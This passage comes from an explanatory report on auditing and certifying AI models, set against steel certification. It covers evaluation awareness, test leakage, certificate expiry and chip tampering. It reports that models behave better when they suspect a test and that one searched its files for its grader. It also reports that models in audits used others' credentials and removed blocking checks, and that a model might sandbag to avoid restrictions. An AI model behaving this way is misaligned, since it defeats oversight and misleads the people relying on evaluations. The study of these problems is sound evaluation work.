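The sampling formula from the first section still works for a narrower claim. Suppose Northmoor has records of a million real requests, and the auditor draws 3,000 at random. If Alder answers all 3,000 acceptably, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of 0.1% or more across the million with 95% confidence. A rate just under 0.1% would still mean almost 1,000 bad answers. The auditor also learns little about whether a user could find a failing prompt by deliberately looking for one, because that user wouldn't choose prompts at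 random.

Long conversations widen the gap. According to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves in real situations. A model might answer the first question properly but give harmful information later, after the user has gradually changed the context. An auditor who judged each of the 3,000 requests separately would miss this.

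A certificate can state a failure rate for a described set of requests, but it can't apply that rate to all requests the way a steel certificate applies a test result to a whole batch. If skilled attackers searched for failures and found none, the certificate should state the time and tools they had, since a longer search might have found some.

### Models that recognise a test

A steel bar cannot react to being tested, but some AI models write in their reasoning that they are probably in a test, and some then behave differently. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

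In a study from September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI compared an early and a late version of an experimental model, both from the same training run. Apollo's Marius Hobbhahn reports in his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that signs of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between the two. The later version also regularly searched its working files for the program that would grade it. The training was meant to improve the model's abilities, and Hobbhahn expects reinforcement learning to have this effect by default at other developers too.

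Newer measurements suggest that he was right about the trend. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and computer tasks, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. A score of 0.89 means the model has an 89% chance of rating a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing would give 50%. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each did better than their predecessors. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

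Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, not how often they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer. They also found that scores depend partly on which model produced the real-use records, so small differences in score between models mean little.

A model's written reasoning can also understate its awareness of being evaluated. Anthropic looked for internal signs of this awareness in its Claude Mythos Preview model. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing organisation AVERI, gives the result as 6.5% for unexpressed awareness and 0.8% for expressed awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six open models, also treats internal signals and written statements as separate things to measure. It found the internal signals even in base models, which have not yet been fine-tuned into assistants.

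Researchers can check whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by altering the signs of a test while keeping the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3, removing or inserting passages about being tested, and counted covert actions (misbehaviour the model conceals). In November 2026, the forum writer peralice used a simpler method in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, giving two Anthropic models a task with a tempting way to cheat and adding one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark.

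| Model and change | Misbehaviour with fewer signs of a test | Misbehaviour with more signs of a test |
|---|---|---|
| o3, thoughts about testing removed | 24.2% | 13.2% |
| o3, thoughts about testing inserted | 24.5% | 18.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, line added | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, line added | 34% | 7% |

In every row, the model behaved better when it had more reason to think it was in a test. The Fable figures come from a single task and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. The o3 figures are firmer evidence, but the effect was only partial.

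Tests can make models look worse than they are in real use as well as better, so an auditor can't correct for the difference just by adding a safety margin. In one OpenAI study, researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen tested whether six models respected warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models mentioned being tested in 57% to 84% of test cases and in 5% to 24% of real ones.

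The researchers think the models often guessed wrongly what the test was for. When models correctly inferred that they should respect warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. The rate was only 22.8% when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for a trick. Hsu and Arnesen matched the test and real cases only approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample. Even so, the study shows that an auditor can't assume she knows the direction of the error.

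### Volkswagen's test detector

This difference is not really between physical and digital objects, because a physical product can contain software that changes its behavior during a test. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests. In a laboratory, a car's wheels turn on rollers while its steering wheel stays almost still. The software monitored the steering, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running, and turned the pollution controls fully on when the readings matched a test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software.

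Whether evidence can respond to being tested matters more than whether it is digital or physical. Compute logs, data files and saved weights stay the same when an auditor examines them, so she can treat them much like metal once she has made sure that nobody changed them beforehand. A running model can respond to being tested, as some cars have, and so can an online service whose operator recognises test questions and sends them to a better model.

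Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy by putting measuring equipment in Volkswagens and driving them on ordinary roads. The closest equivalent for a model is to observe it in real use, as OpenAI did with its Codex records, but outsiders rarely have such records. Replaying real conversations in a test is a weaker substitute, because OpenAI found that models can notice inconsistencies in the simulated replies from their tools. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and use, and with audits that search for failures. Infobae reports that models in these audits used other people's credentials and removed checks that blocked their progress.

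Volkswagen's engineers wrote its test detector on purpose, so investigators could look for the code and for the people responsible. A model can develop the same ability, called evaluation awareness, without anyone intending it. Hobbhahn describes a short training run in which evaluation awareness increased even though researchers had removed every example that mentioned being tested. Alder's test results could therefore be misleading even if Northmoor truthfully declared that it had built no test detector into the model.

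Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to a model's raw reasoning, its internal signals, and tools for suppressing the signals associated with tests. Apollo makes its money from such evaluations and would benefit from the access, but the o3 experiment supports its case, because nobody could have edited the model's reasoning through an ordinary API. Hobbhahn warns that any attempt to remove evaluation awareness might only make it less visible.

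A certificate for a behavioural test should state how often the model mentioned being tested, whether the tester looked for signs that it recognised the test without saying so, and how the results compared with real use. If the tester checked none of these, the certificate is only weak evidence of how the model behaves outside tests. Recognising a test is less likely to distort a model's score when the test measures knowledge, though a model could deliberately answer badly if it had learned that a high score brings restrictions.

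### Repetition and expiry

A large advantage of digital evidence over steel is that testing doesn't use it up. A mill can pull only a sample of its plates until they break, because the test destroys them. Northmoor can give ten auditors identical copies of Alder, and each can ask it all 500 exam questions. They should get the same result, apart from small differences caused by randomness and rounding.

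However, the questions become less useful once the developer has seen them. Steelmakers have known for generations how a tensile test works, and this knowledge doesn't help weak steel to pass. But if Northmoor obtains the chemistry exam, it can train Alder on the answers, and every test run over the internet sends Northmoor the questions again. An auditor can repeat a test without limit only if the test is public or if she runs the model on machines that the developer can't read. If the test is public, she has to suspect that the model has learned it.

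Steel certificates rarely go out of date, because a plate in a yard stays much the same unless someone welds or heats it. Developers change models and the software around them all the time. Whether a change affects a certificate depends on the claim:

| Change | Compute total | Data claim | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| New standing instructions for the model | Still valid | Still valid | Needs a new test |
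| A new tool, such as web search | Still valid | Still valid | Needs a new test |
| Further training | Add the new operations | Check the new data | Needs a new test |
| The test questions leak | Still valid | Still valid | The old score stands; later scores are suspect |

A single expiry date would not suit certificates for AI claims. Brundage and colleagues propose that each certificate name the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and lapse or drop to a lower grade when those conditions change materially. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as company governance once or twice a year, review training runs and releases as they happen, and monitor the behaviour of online services continuously.

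It is hard to decide which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus. Retesting after every change would be cheap for an exam like Alder's but could miss small drops in the score. With the run-to-run variation assumed earlier, an auditor who compared one run before the change with one after it couldn't confidently distinguish a drop of less than about six percentage points from chance. Ten runs before and ten after would lower that threshold to about two points. A sensible certificate would state in advance how large a drop cancels it and how many runs the auditor will use to look for one.

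### Opening the chips

Digital evidence depends on physical machines. A hardware attestation is convincing only if the signing key has stayed inside its chip, and the signature can't show whether it has. Scher and Thiergart point out that someone who extracts the key from a chip designed to report its location could make the chip appear to be anywhere. A copied key could also sign false statements about training.

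At AAL-4, Brundage and colleagues would therefore have inspectors destroy sample chips to look for tampering, just as steel testers destroy a test piece to learn about the rest of the steel. If 1% of Northmoor's 10,000 chips were compromised, inspectors would need to open about 300 to have a 95% chance of finding one, provided they recognised the tampering. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, those 300 chips would cost about $9 million.

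Such a test is good for finding a fault that the factory built into a whole batch, because the chips in a batch should be alike, but poor for finding one chip that Northmoor's staff have altered. One altered chip could be enough to forge a certificate for a small fine-tuning run like the hospital chatbot's, though a false record of Alder's training would need signatures from many chips. Opening a chip also destroys it, so the inspectors have to infer the condition of the remaining chips from the ones they opened.

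The remaining chips need physical protection. Scher and Thiergart describe an enclosure that would destroy the chip inside if it detected tampering, but engineers would first have to design and test it. Inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Northmoor would have to let them into the building, but Scher and Thiergart argue that such access can often substitute for technical methods that are not ready.
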